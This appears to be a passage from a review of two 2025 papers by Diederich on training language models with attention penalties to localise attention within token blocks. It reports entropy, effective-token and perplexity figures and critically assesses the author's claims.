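In the first experiments in *AILA*, Diederich (2025) trained two-layer models with 23 million parameters on Wikipedia text, using every five consecutive tokens as a block. The table converts the reported entropies into an effective number of tokens.

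| Locality setting | Attention entropy (bits) | Effective number of tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (most local) | 5.36 | 41 | 8.51 |
| 0.8 | 7.01 | 129 | 9.81 |
| 0.6 | 7.14 | 141 | 4.65 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 7.18 | 145 | 4.66 |

Attention within one five-token block could have at most 2.32 bits of entropy. Even the strictest setting therefore spread attention over the equivalent of about eight blocks, and it nearly doubled the perplexity. Diederich recommends 0.6 as the best compromise, but attention at that setting was hardly more concentrated than with no penalty. Diederich also says users can adjust the setting without retraining, but the performance figures come from models trained separately for each value.

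In a follow-up, *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, Diederich (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on one of the author's own books, placing block boundaries where the meaning of neighbouring words changed and applying most of the penalty in the last few layers. Average perplexity over five runs was slightly higher with the penalty, at 7.87 compared with 7.57 without it. Attention was no more concentrated overall, with an entropy of 2.43 bits compared with 2.42, but the score for how well it followed the blocks rose from 0.12 to 0.19. A uniform penalty lowered entropy slightly, to 2.31 bits, but raised perplexity to 9.27. Diederich leaves for future work changing the setting on a finished model and asking people whether the resulting attention patterns help them understand its predictions.
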